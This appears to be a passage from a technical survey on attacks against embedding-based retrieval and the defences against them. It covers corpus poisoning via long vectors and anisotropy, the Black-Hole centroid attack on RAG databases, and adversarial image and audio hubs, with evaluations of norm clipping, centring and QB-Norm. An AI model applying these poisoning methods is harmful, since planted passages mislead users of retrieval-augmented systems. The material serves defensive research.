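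| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 (same as cosine similarity) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Even the loosest cap on vector length stopped most of the attack, and the lengths from ArguAna roughly explain why. A planted passage of length 8.51 can outscore a genuine one of length 1.69 on dot product with about a fifth of the genuine passage's cosine. With length capped at 2.25, it needs three quarters of that cosine, and with a cap of 1.75 it needs 97%.

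The cap also lowered accuracy by between three and five percentage points, because Contriever learned to rank by dot product and the vector lengths contain some of the information about relevance. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas note that developers usually train retrievers with the dot product because it does better on longer passages.

The success rates in the table probably make the defence look more effective than it is. Zhong and colleagues describe no attack designed with the cap in mind, and an attacker who knew about it would optimise the embedding's direction instead of its length. They also warn that attacks on narrower sets of queries, which need extra length less, may not produce embeddings of unusual length at all.

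Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a related defence against an attacker who adapts to it. They removed every passage with a larger norm than any genuine passage. On Contriever-MS, this caught the passages that GASLITE produces by default. They then added a penalty for large norms to GASLITE's objective. Ten passages made this way reached the top 10 for 9.6% of unseen queries about a topic, while older attacks did so for almost none.

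Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a way around the filter and expect a better-tuned attack to do more. But GASLITE succeeded on nearly every query in this setting without the filter, so the filter still prevented about nine tenths of its successes. Success also fell sharply once they pushed the norms of the planted passages below 2, near the top of the range for genuine passages. Limiting the norm therefore works fairly well for Contriever-MS even when the attacker knows about the limit, though the evidence covers only one model and one adapted attack.

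A norm filter cannot catch planted passages whose embeddings have ordinary lengths. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) attacked both the retriever's training data and its corpus. They added grammatical errors to a fifth of the training questions and to the passages that answer them, which taught the model to associate ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. They then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the corpus. At least one of these passages appeared in the top five results for 52% of SQuAD questions with errors, compared with 1.5% of questions without errors.

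The norms of the altered passages overlapped with those of clean ones, so Long and colleagues concluded that filtering by norm may not be enough. The overlap is unsurprising because the passages were normal text with a few mistakes, and the change was in the model. The test may also be weak, because the paper describes computing the embedding norms with GPT-2, whereas a real filter would use the retriever's norms. The result does not contradict the success of norm clipping, because that was against an attack on an unaltered model.

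### Dot-product and cosine models compared

If length is such an advantage, models that use the dot product should be easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that they are. Their tests on eight topics gave the following average success rates for the top 10, with the models grouped by measure:

| Model | Measure | 1 passage | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% |
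| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% |

With ten passages, the attack succeeded on an average of 79% of queries for the four dot-product models and 52% for the five cosine models. Most of the difference comes from two closely related versions of Contriever. Without them, the averages are 58% and 52% with ten passages, and 27% and 26% with one. Two of the cosine models, Arctic and E5, were also easier to attack than the dot-product models ANCE and mMPNet, so the table is weak evidence about dot-product models in general.

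Comparing mMPNet with aMPNet is more informative because both started from the same pretrained network. The attack succeeded about twice as often on mMPNet, which uses the dot product, with ten passages and about five times as often with one. But the models also differ in their fine-tuning and in how they combine token vectors into one embedding, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity measure. A proper experiment would train the same network twice on the same data and change only the measure.

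The planted passages provide better evidence that length matters. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, on dot-product models, these passages had much longer vectors than genuine ones, and that the attack succeeded more often on models where the vectors were longer. In their simulated perfect attack, they gave the planted vectors a length that only 1% of genuine passages exceed. On Contriever-MS, the real text GASLITE produced could outperform the simulation because its vectors were even longer.

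### When embeddings crowd into one region

The success rates for the five cosine models range from 27% to 79%, and vector length cannot explain the differences. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that anisotropy does, which they measured as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of texts. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, this average would be about zero, and in 768 dimensions the cosine of a random pair would typically differ from zero by only about 1/√768, or 0.04. MiniLM is close to this even spread. E5 gives random texts a high similarity, and it was consistently easier to attack.

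At first sight it is not clear why this should help an attacker, since genuine passages also score higher in a crowded space. A simplified model suggests an answer. Suppose each embedding of length 1 combines a part that is the same for all texts with an individual part at right angles to it. If r is the average cosine between random texts, and c is the cosine between the individual parts of two particular texts, their overall cosine is

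r + (1 − r) c

This rises with c for any r, so r doesn't change the order of genuine passages. A planted passage can combine the two parts in a different proportion. Its best direction is the average of the queries, in which their individual parts partly cancel and the shared part remains. As the previous section showed, this direction's average similarity to a large set of queries is the square root of the queries' average similarity to each other.

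Take a topic where the individual parts of the queries have an average cosine of 0.3 with one another, while the tenth-best genuine passage for each query has 0.6. A planted passage then has to beat the following scores:

| Average cosine of random texts | Planted passage | Tenth-best genuine passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √0.30 = 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.69 | √0.78 = 0.88 | 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.88 |

In the second row, the planted passage scores slightly higher, at 0.885 to 0.876. The queries and the genuine passages have the same individual parts in both cases, but the attack fails in the evenly spread space and succeeds in the crowded one. Real embeddings are less tidy, but the model shows how anisotropy could help an attacker without making ordinary search worse. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that anisotropy does not seem to affect ordinary performance.

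They describe the link between anisotropy and vulnerability as a hypothesis and leave its causes to future work. Their single-query tests allow a rough check, because they report how similar an unrelated, unoptimised message was to 50 queries on average:

| Cosine model | Similarity of an unrelated message | Success with 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 70.4% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 45.0% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 79.0% |
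| MiniLM | 0.02 | 37.9% |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 26.5% |

The two models with the lowest similarities were the hardest to attack, but Arctic doesn't fit the pattern. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.7, where 1 means the two orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. With five models, chance would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in nine. The models also aren't independent, since Arctic's developers built it on E5.

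Other properties track the attack's success on the same five models equally well. Their ordinary retrieval accuracy on MS MARCO has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the attack's success, so one could also conclude that accurate models are more vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested three newer cosine models, and adding them lowers the correlation between similarity and success to about 0.5. Most of the drop comes from Stella, which had a higher message similarity than Arctic (0.20) but was the hardest of all eight to attack, with a success rate of 20%.

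This check could understate the link because it uses a query paired with an unrelated message as a stand-in for random pairs of texts. Anisotropy remains a plausible cause with a clear mechanism. Researchers could test it by training versions of one model with different degrees of anisotropy and attacking each version. As a defence, Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest training models to spread their embeddings more evenly.

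### What normalising changes

Rescaling every vector to length 1 turns A into (0.96, 0.28), B into (0.6, 0.8) and C into (0.32, 0.95). This removes B's advantage under the dot product and C's under Euclidean distance, so all three measures now put A first. The attacker can now change only the passage's direction.

Scoring with cosine similarity does no harm to a model trained that way, because its scores never depended on vector length, but it can lower the accuracy of a model trained with the dot product. In the last row of the clipping table, Contriever's accuracy falls from 56.7% to 49.8% when cosine similarity replaces the dot product.

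Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosine between two embeddings can change without changing the model's predictions. They studied linear recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that the dot products between users and items predict what people choose. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first component of every item vector by 3 and divide the first component of every user vector by 3, each dot product between a user and an item stays the same, and so do the predictions. But the items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. Rescaling the second component instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

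Whether training settles on one of these scales depends on regularisation, the penalty it places on large values. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus compared two common forms. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, every rescaling is an equally good solution and the cosines are arbitrary. One such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique, but the choice of penalty still influences them. Steck and colleagues suggest either training with cosine similarity or comparing items in the original data space.

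How much of this applies to text retrieval depends on the model. The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues has separate networks for questions and passages, and each ends with a learned scale for every component of its vector. Multiplying a scale in one network and dividing the matching scale in the other by the same number would leave all the dot products unchanged. Training depends only on the dot products, so it doesn't fully determine the cosines here either. In practice the cosines are unlikely to be arbitrary, because both networks start from the same pretrained weights.

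Contriever uses one network for queries and passages, so any rescaling affects both and changes the dot products. Its 49.8% accuracy with cosine similarity also shows that its cosines still contain much information about relevance. When a model is trained on cosine similarity, as E5 and MiniLM are, rescaling a component changes the scores that training optimises, so the rescaling argument does not apply. Their cosines have a definite meaning for the training task, but this does not guarantee that they will resist a text written to exploit them.

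Normalising also doesn't change anisotropy, because the angles between the vectors stay the same. Vector length already has no effect on E5's scores, yet ten planted passages still reached the top 10 for 70% of unseen queries about a topic.

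## Vectors that are close to almost everything

Some items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. They arise by chance in ordinary collections because of how distances behave in high-dimensional spaces. An attacker can use the same geometry to plant hubs that are near neighbours of far more queries.

### How distances even out

*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) compared each query's distance to the nearest and farthest of a million random points. The farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, roughly ten times as far in 10 dimensions, and only four times as far in 20.

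This happens because a squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent and of similar size, their total grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but its random variation grows only with √d because large and small terms partly cancel. The variation relative to the total therefore shrinks as 1/√d. Beyer and colleagues proved more generally that, for a fixed number of points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1 if the spread of the distances shrinks towards zero relative to their average. In one of their examples, every dimension was correlated with every other, and the distances still evened out almost as fast as with independent dimensions.

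Retrieval with 768 dimensions would hardly work if text embeddings behaved like random points. But points on a flat plane inside a 100-dimensional space behave like points in two dimensions, and Beyer and colleagues found that their distances stay well separated. Clusters also help, because a query inside a tight cluster is clearly closer to that cluster's members than to everything else, though a query that falls between clusters doesn't get this benefit. Trained embeddings presumably benefit from both effects, since texts on one subject tend to cluster.

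### Hubs that arise by chance

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, but the counts can be very uneven. They generated 10,000 random points in a cube and set k to 5:

| Dimensions | Skewness of the counts | Rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the centroid |
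|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 1.54 | −0.80 |
| 100 | 5.45 | −0.87 |

Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and rises as the upper tail gets longer. In three dimensions, the number of nearest-neighbor lists each point appeared in varied about as much as chance would suggest. In 100 dimensions, a few points, mostly near the centroid, appeared in a great many lists.

Let V be the total variance of the data, which is the average squared distance of the points from their centroid. For a point at distance ρ from the centroid, the average squared distance to the data is ρ² + V, so points near the centroid are closer, on average, to everything. This is also true in three dimensions, but there 10,000 points are dense enough that almost every point has others right beside it, and a central point farther away is not among its nearest neighbours. In 100 dimensions no point has such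 close neighbours, so being slightly closer on average is enough to make a central point a nearest neighbour of many others.

Radovanović and colleagues also proved that, for normally distributed data, the advantage of central points grows with the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, a typical point is about 10 from the centroid and averages 14.1 from the other points. A point two standard deviations closer to the centroid is 8.6 from it and averages 13.1 from the others. The distances from any one point have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so being 1.0 closer on average puts this point on many more nearest-neighbor lists.

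Hubs nevertheless lie in a sparse part of the space. As the number of dimensions grows, the points' distances to the centroid become nearly equal, as all other distances do, so the points form a shell around the centroid. The hubs are the few points on the shell's inner edge.

Radovanović and colleagues then examined 50 real datasets, including medical measurements, gene activity and word frequencies in texts. The skewness of the counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data really vary in. In most of the datasets, hubs tended to be close to the centre of their own cluster, and their distance from the centre of the whole dataset mattered less.

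They also found no hubs in normally distributed data compared by cosine. These data surround the origin evenly, so no direction is more central than any other, but a model whose embeddings crowd into one region does have a central direction.

Hubs in a text index can keep most of the corpus out of search results. *HypRAG* (2026) measured hubs with 100,000 MS MARCO passages and 6,980 queries. With one method of combining token vectors into a passage vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any query's top 10. At least 30% would have been left out in any case, because the queries' top-10 lists had only 69,800 places in total. But about 2,550 passages filled all of those places, an average of 27 each. The paper presents this as a severe case, so it doesn't show how common hubs are in ordinary systems.

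### The empty centre

Natural hubs have only a small part of the advantage that a vector at the centroid would have, because they are only slightly closer to it than other points are. Take two independent points x and y from a distribution with mean c and total variance V. Measuring both from c and multiplying out gives

average ‖x − y‖² = average ‖x − c‖² + average ‖y − c‖² − 2 × average (x − c)·(y − c)

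The first two terms on the right each equal V. The last is zero because the two points deviate from the mean independently. Two points are therefore about √(2V) apart, but each is about √V from the centroid, which is 29% less.

In the 100-dimensional example, the centroid is about 10 away from a typical point, while the nearest of 10,000 other points is usually about 11 away. A vector planted at the centroid would therefore be the nearest neighbour of most points in the collection.

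Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not occur when a point's neighbours are defined as all the points within a fixed distance. A distance threshold uses this definition, but it does not reliably keep out a planted vector. If the queries resemble the stored items, a cutoff between √V and √(2V) rejects most genuine items but still accepts a vector at the centroid for most queries, so excluding that vector would require a stricter cutoff.

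Under cosine similarity, the attacker can choose only a direction, and the square-root formula for the mean direction applies. If unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0.7 with each other, the mean direction has an average cosine of √0.7, or about 0.84, with them. For a typical query, a genuine passage has to score above about 0.84 to outrank a vector in that direction.

Normalising takes away some of the centroid's advantage, and how much depends on how crowded the embeddings are. For vectors of length 1 with an average cosine of r, the average squared distances are:

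| Average cosine r | Between two stored vectors, 2 − 2r | To the centroid, 1 − r | To the centroid rescaled to length 1, 2 − 2√r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

All the vectors lie on a sphere. Their centroid is inside it, and rescaling moves the centroid out to the surface. The attacker loses about half of the advantage in this step when r is 0.1, but very little when r is 0.7.

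### The Black-Hole Attack

Li and colleagues used this geometry to design an attack that needs no queries. They call the area around the centroid the black-hole region. When they embedded passages from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, they found almost no vectors near the centroid. After dividing the vectors into 100 clusters, they found the same gap around the cluster centers.

The attacker starts with a copy of some or all of the stored vectors, or with vectors from a similar public dataset. They divide these into clusters, compute each cluster's centroid, and plant vectors very close to it, with more for larger clusters. Each planted vector comes with whatever text the attacker wants readers to see.

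Clustering makes a large difference. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 vectors among 100,000. When all of them were at the centroid of the whole database, they took about 30% of the top-10 places. All 1,000 were at practically the same point, so they probably filled some queries' results completely and were absent from most others. Spread over 100 cluster centroids, the same number of vectors took about 80% of the places. With cosine similarity and an exact search, the shares were:

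| Model | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 93.7% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| BGE | 94.7% | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| GTE | 72.5% | 57.9% | 64.5% |

The figure of up to 99.85% in the paper's abstract is the share of HotpotQA queries with at least one planted vector in the top 10. Approximate indexes offered little protection because they gave similar results to exact search in most cases.

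Contriever was easier to attack under Euclidean distance, as expected from the geometry. The planted vectors' share of the places rose from 80.5% to 97.1% on MS MARCO and from 83.1% to 98.0% on Natural Questions.

The attack weakens quickly when the attacker can plant fewer vectors. These are the shares for Contriever under cosine similarity:

| Planted vectors, as a share of the database | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
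|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.3% | 31.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.5% | 47.5% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| 1.0% | 93.7% | 80.5% | 83.1% |
| 1.5% | 93.7% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

With 1% planted, each of the 100 clusters gets about ten planted vectors, just enough to fill a top 10, which probably explains why adding more has no effect. With 0.1%, each cluster gets about one, which can fill only 10% of a top 10. Planted vectors took 19 to 31% of the places, so some came from neighbouring clusters. The same happened in the top 50 at the 1% rate, where planted vectors took 75 to 80% of the places. That is about 40 places for each query, and three clusters can supply only about 30 vectors.

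To measure the effect on answers, Li and colleagues poisoned the database of LongRAG, an existing question-answering system. They scored its answers by F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one. F1 fell from 49.7 to 24.6 on HotpotQA, from 46.3 to 23.2 on 2WikiMQA, a similar set, and from 20.9 to 3.2 on a third set, MuSiQue. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model could still answer some questions from what it had learned in training. The F1 scores don't show how often the model repeated the attacker's text.

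#### The theorem and its limits

Li and colleagues also prove that a centroid attracts its neighbours when the vectors are normally distributed. Let V again be the total variance, M the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's main directions, and L the largest of those variances. For n stored vectors and a failure probability δ, define

t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the centroid is closer to a given stored vector than any other stored vector is, provided that

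2 (V − 2√(M t₂)) > (1 − 1/n) (V + 2√(M t₁) + 2L t₁)

The left side is a lower bound on the squared distance to the nearest other vector, and the right side is an upper bound on the squared distance to the centroid. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2. If we ignore the correction terms and 1/n, the condition reduces to 2V > V.

The theorem requires the variance to be spread over many directions, with none dominating. The number of directions must be large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Multiplying the number of vectors by ten adds only 2.3 to t₂, so a database can grow a great deal before the condition fails.

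Their numerical example has a million vectors, with V = 1.396, M = 0.00331 and L = 0.0108 estimated from real embeddings. They state a failure probability of 0.1 but use the values for 0.05, t₁ = 3.69 and t₂ = 17.50, instead of 3.00 and 16.81. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the inequality holds for both probabilities (1.83 > 1.70 for 0.05, and 1.85 > 1.66 for 0.1).

Real embeddings fit the theorem less well than this example suggests. For a million normally distributed vectors with these variances, the centroid should be the nearest neighbour of a given vector at least 95% of the time. Li and colleagues tested real HotpotQA embeddings from three BGE models under Euclidean distance. In a database of 100 vectors, the centroid was the nearest neighbour about 99% of the time, but with 100,000 vectors that share fell to between 39% and 66%.

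This is probably because vectors drawn from a normal distribution form one smooth cloud, while real texts cluster by subject and many have a close neighbour on the same subject. When Li and colleagues used clusters of about 100 vectors, the local centroid was closest at least 84% of the time under Euclidean distance and 74% under cosine. The theorem therefore explains why a central vector is close to so many others, but it overestimates how many a single centroid is close to in a large, varied collection. The results were nearly the same for queries as for stored vectors, so the attacker doesn't need any queries.

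#### What the attacker needs

The attack makes the strong assumption that the attacker can write vectors directly into the database, for example through a shared dataset with ready-made embeddings. It fails if the system computes every embedding itself from the submitted text. Many models also rescale their output to length 1, and with those models no text can produce a vector at a centroid inside the unit sphere.

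Text can still be written so that its embedding approaches the right direction, as GASLITE does. But when queries covered all subjects, a hundred GASLITE passages reached the top 10 for at most 20% of queries on most models. This isn't a fair comparison with Li and colleagues' result, because they used a corpus of 100,000 passages and GASLITE was tested on the full MS MARCO corpus of 8.8 million. To make up 1% of the full corpus, an attacker would have to plant 88,000 vectors.

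The small databases may also have made the attack easier. Li and colleagues used about 1% of MS MARCO. If they sampled at random, most queries had no passage in the database that answered them, so the planted vectors only had to outscore weak matches.

### Hubs made from images and sounds

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, planted hubs without writing any vectors. They attacked models such as ImageBind and CLIP, which embed text and images in one space so that a caption can retrieve a picture. ImageBind also embeds sound there.

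The attacker takes any picture, such as an advertisement, and computes the centroid of some sample queries. They then follow the gradient to alter the pixels until the picture's embedding points as nearly as possible towards that centroid. The changes are slight, so a person still sees the advertisement. Gradients are a much better guide here than for text because pixels can change by small amounts. The same method works on audio. One slightly altered recording of a barking dog matched the caption "Soothing jazz tunes".

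In the main test, the collection held 5,000 photographs and the queries were 25,000 captions. Zhang and colleagues computed the centroid from only 100 random captions. On ImageBind, a single hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The correct photograph ranked first for 10.9% of captions, down from 48.4%. It stayed in the top 10 for about 80%, because a single hub can push it down by only one place. On the other three models, the hubs ranked first for 62% to 98% of captions on average.

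The average cosine similarities on ImageBind explain why one picture can do so well:

| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random photograph and the captions | 0.014 |
| A caption and the other captions | 0.219 |
| A photograph and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The planted hub and the captions | 0.392 |
| The captions' centroid and the captions | 0.454 |

The formula for the mean direction predicts √0.219, or 0.468, for the last row, which is close to the measured value. Captions and photographs occupy separate regions of the space, so even a correct photograph is not very close to its caption. The hub is a picture whose embedding is near the middle of the captions, and on average it scores higher than the correct photograph.

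Zhang and colleagues also aimed hubs at the medoid, the most central real caption in the sample. These hubs ranked first for only 11.8% of captions, compared with 85.1% for hubs aimed at the centroid. This is good evidence that the attack relies on the empty centre.

The hubs were weaker when the queries were also images. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, they ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. They reached the top 10 for 67% to 91% of queries, but ten results are 5% of that collection. In the most resistant case, the hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. Genuine images are closer to an image query than to a caption, so a hub needs a higher score to outrank them. The 85% success rate is therefore weak evidence about text search in a large corpus.

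#### Universal and concept-specific hubs

A universal hub is easy to notice because it appears for nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for single concepts by computing the centroid from a narrower set of captions. They defined a concept either as all captions containing a particular word or as one of 1,000 clusters of captions. The results on ImageBind were:

| Type of hub | Ranked first, intended captions | Top 10, intended captions | Ranked first, other captions | Top 10, other captions |
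|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 99.0% | n/a | n/a |
| One word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| One cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their embeddings are more spread out than those in a cluster, and one picture can't be close to them all. The clusters averaged 25 captions, and each photograph has five, so some clusters may cover only a few photographs. Attacking such a cluster is not much harder than attacking a single known query.

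The perfect score may also be too optimistic, because the attacker seems to have computed the centroids from the same captions used in the test. A fairer test took the attacker's captions from a different collection, of video clip descriptions. Hubs for clusters still ranked first for 91.1% of the intended captions, while universal hubs fell to 35.8%. With captions of bird photographs, the figures were 71.6% and 4.8%. An attacker whose sample queries come from a different collection therefore does much better by targeting a concept that both collections share than by targeting every query.

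Zhang and colleagues also attacked models whose weights the attacker did not have. They tested each of four models with universal hubs built on the other three. The hubs ranked first for about 76% of captions on ImageBind and on one version of CLIP, which share much of their image network, but for 0.2% or less on the other two models. Another method needs only the embeddings a service returns, but after up to 100,000 requests its hubs ranked first for at most 5% of captions on any model. They also attacked an image search application from the database company Pinecone, using a public version of CLIP in place of the application's proprietary one. The hubs reached the top five for 31.7% of image queries, so a fairly close guess at the model was enough for a modest attack.

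## Correcting for hubs and detecting planted ones

A planted hub succeeds because it sits near the middle of many queries' embeddings. A defender can change the vectors or the scores so that being in the middle is no advantage, or can look for stored items that turn up in too many searches and remove them. Researchers developed most of the corrections before planted hubs appeared, only to reduce the harm that natural hubs do.

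### Correcting the vectors

The simplest correction is centring followed by normalisation, which Li and colleagues call CL2. The system computes the mean m of the stored vectors, subtracts it from every stored vector and every query, and rescales the results to length 1:

x → (x − m) / ‖x − m‖

Suppose the genuine items are A = (4, 3, 0) and B = (4, −3, 0), so their mean is (4, 0, 0). An attacker plants (5, 0, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean. A user's query is (4, 1, 3).

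| Item | Cosine before centring | Vector minus the mean | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | (0, 3, 0) | 0.32 |
| B | 0.51 | (0, −3, 0) | −0.32 |
| Planted | 0.78 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.00 |

The query and both genuine items have a first component of 4, and the planted vector came first on the strength of that component alone. Centring turns the query into (0, 1, 3), which has nothing in common with the planted vector. (The mean here leaves out the planted item, which would barely move it in a large corpus.)

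The earlier model of a crowded space shows how much this helps. There a genuine passage scores r + (1 − r)c, where r is the average cosine of random texts and c the cosine between the individual parts of passage and query, while a vector in the shared direction scores √r. The passage therefore outranks the planted vector when

c > √r / (1 + √r)

With r at 0.7, c has to exceed 0.46. Centring brings r close to zero for the database as a whole, and then any positive c is enough. But passages on one subject still have a lot in common after centring, so a vector in the middle of their cluster keeps some of its advantage.

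Li and colleagues tested three other corrections, all from research on few-shot image classification, in which a program sorts images into new classes after seeing only a few examples of each.

The first is Z-score normalisation (ZN). Li and colleagues describe it as giving every dimension a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. In *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe a different operation, which subtracts the average of each vector's own components and then divides by their standard deviation. This removes the direction in which all components are equal and gives every vector the same length. The mean of the data can still be far from zero, so hubs can remain.

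Xu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating the Sample Selection Bias in Few-shot Learning*, proposed the second, Task Centroid Projection Removing (TCPR). It estimates the direction c that all classes in a task have in common, removes that direction from every image's vector, and rescales the result:

x → x − (x·c) c

This leaves the features that distinguish the classes. Li and colleagues adapted the correction to search by computing c separately for each query, as the direction of the centroid of the items it retrieves, which changes the effect a great deal. The corrected query is at right angles to c, and c points along the sum of the query's neighbours if they all have equal weight, so its average dot product with those neighbours is exactly zero. The correction therefore removes what the query had in common with its best matches, whether planted or genuine.

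The third is noHub. Trosten and colleagues prove that vectors spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, because their mean is zero and no region is denser than another. A perfectly even spread would ignore what the items mean, so noHub looks for a compromise by minimising

α × (loss of local similarity) + (1 − α) × (unevenness of the spread)

where α sets the balance. It computes new positions for all the items in a task at once, including the queries. That is practical for a few classes of images, but a database of 100,000 vectors has about 5 billion pairs.

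Li and colleagues ran all four against their Black-Hole Attack, with Contriever embeddings and planted vectors making up 1% of the database. They measured the planted vectors' share of the top-10 places. They also measured, apparently on a clean database, how much of the original top 10 each correction kept:

| Correction | Planted, HotpotQA | Planted, MS MARCO | Planted, Natural Questions | Kept, HotpotQA | Kept, MS MARCO | Kept, Natural Questions |
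|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TCPR | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 13.9% | 47.3% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| CL2 | 1.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 58.7% | 76.7% | 66.8% |
| ZN | 83.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 85.8% | 89.7% | 87.5% |

TCPR's success against the attack is of little use, because returning ten items at random would also have cut the planted share to about 1% and kept almost as many of the original results. noHub loses nearly as many of the original results as TCPR, and planted items still take almost half the places on Natural Questions.

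ZN neither helps nor hurts much, which suggests that Li and colleagues ran the version that standardises each vector separately. The other version standardises each dimension across the data, which includes centring, so it should have changed the rankings about as much as CL2 did.

CL2 offers the best trade-off, and it may harm retrieval less than it appears to in the table. The "kept" columns measure agreement with the old ranking, not relevance. If natural hubs ranked higher than their relevance justified, a good correction should replace them. And if a question has one good answer at the top of the list, replacing the results further down loses nothing. These explanations are unlikely to hold for TCPR or noHub, which replace nearly everything. MS MARCO and Natural Questions come with known answers, so researchers could measure the loss of relevant passages directly.

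Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about any of these corrections. An attacker who knew about CL2 could compute the same mean, choose positions that are central after centring, and add the mean back before planting the vectors.

### Correcting the scores

Querybank Normalisation (QB-Norm) leaves the vectors alone. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, developed it for finding videos, images and sounds with text queries. The system keeps a bank of N sample queries b₁ to b_N and measures in advance how similar each stored item g is to all of them. When a new query q arrives, it computes

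corrected score = e^(β s(q, g)) / Σ e^(β s(bᵢ, g))

where s is the original similarity and β sets the strength of the correction. An item that is close to most of the bank has a large denominator and so a low score.

The average similarities on ImageBind show why this works against a universal hub. The hub has a cosine of about 0.39 with captions of every kind, so the numerator and all N terms in the denominator are e^(0.39β), and its score is 1/N for any β. A photograph has a cosine of about 0.31 with its own caption and 0.01 with others, so its score for the right caption is about e^(0.30β)/N, which is higher than the hub's.

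The correction also helps when nobody is attacking. In one video search test by Bogolin and colleagues, it raised the share of queries whose correct video came first from 14.9% to 17.3%, using captions from the training data as the bank. Using the test queries themselves gave 17.5%, so a defender can do nearly as well with queries that are only similar to future ones. But with a poorly matched bank of captions from a film dataset, the plain formula cut accuracy to 11.6%. Bogolin and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the scores only when the query's best match is an item that also came first for some query in the bank. With the film captions, this version neither reduced nor improved accuracy.

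Zhang and colleagues tested that version against their planted hubs on ImageBind:

| Type of hub | Ranked first, no defence | Ranked first, QB-Norm | Top 10, no defence | Top 10, QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| One word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| One cluster | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

The figures for hubs aimed at a word or cluster cover only the captions those hubs targeted. With a universal hub in the collection, QB-Norm ranked the correct photograph first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more than the 48.4% before the attack.

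QB-Norm fails against concept-specific hubs because it penalises items that are close to typical queries, and these hubs are not close to them. Few queries in a general bank concern any one concept, so most terms in the hub's denominator are small, just as they are for a genuine photograph. The formula therefore cannot separate a picture that shows the concept from one whose pixels an attacker has altered to match it. QB-Norm even makes cluster hubs harder to notice, since it reduced how often they came first for unrelated captions from 8.6% to 0.1%.

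Adding more queries about the concept would raise the hub's denominator, but the defender would have to do so for every concept an attacker might choose. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a representative bank could need millions or billions of queries. The system must also compare each new item with the bank. If it does so only periodically, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. With a variant that is over 100 times faster, universal hubs again appeared in the top 10 for 45.2% of captions.

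These hubs were made without knowledge of QB-Norm, and Zhang and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to it to future work. They did test an adaptive attacker against a different defence, which distorts images before embedding them, for instance by compression or blurring. These distortions lowered ordinary top-1 accuracy by 14.1% on average. When the attacker included the same distortions while making a universal hub, the hub still ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind.

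### Counting how often items turn up

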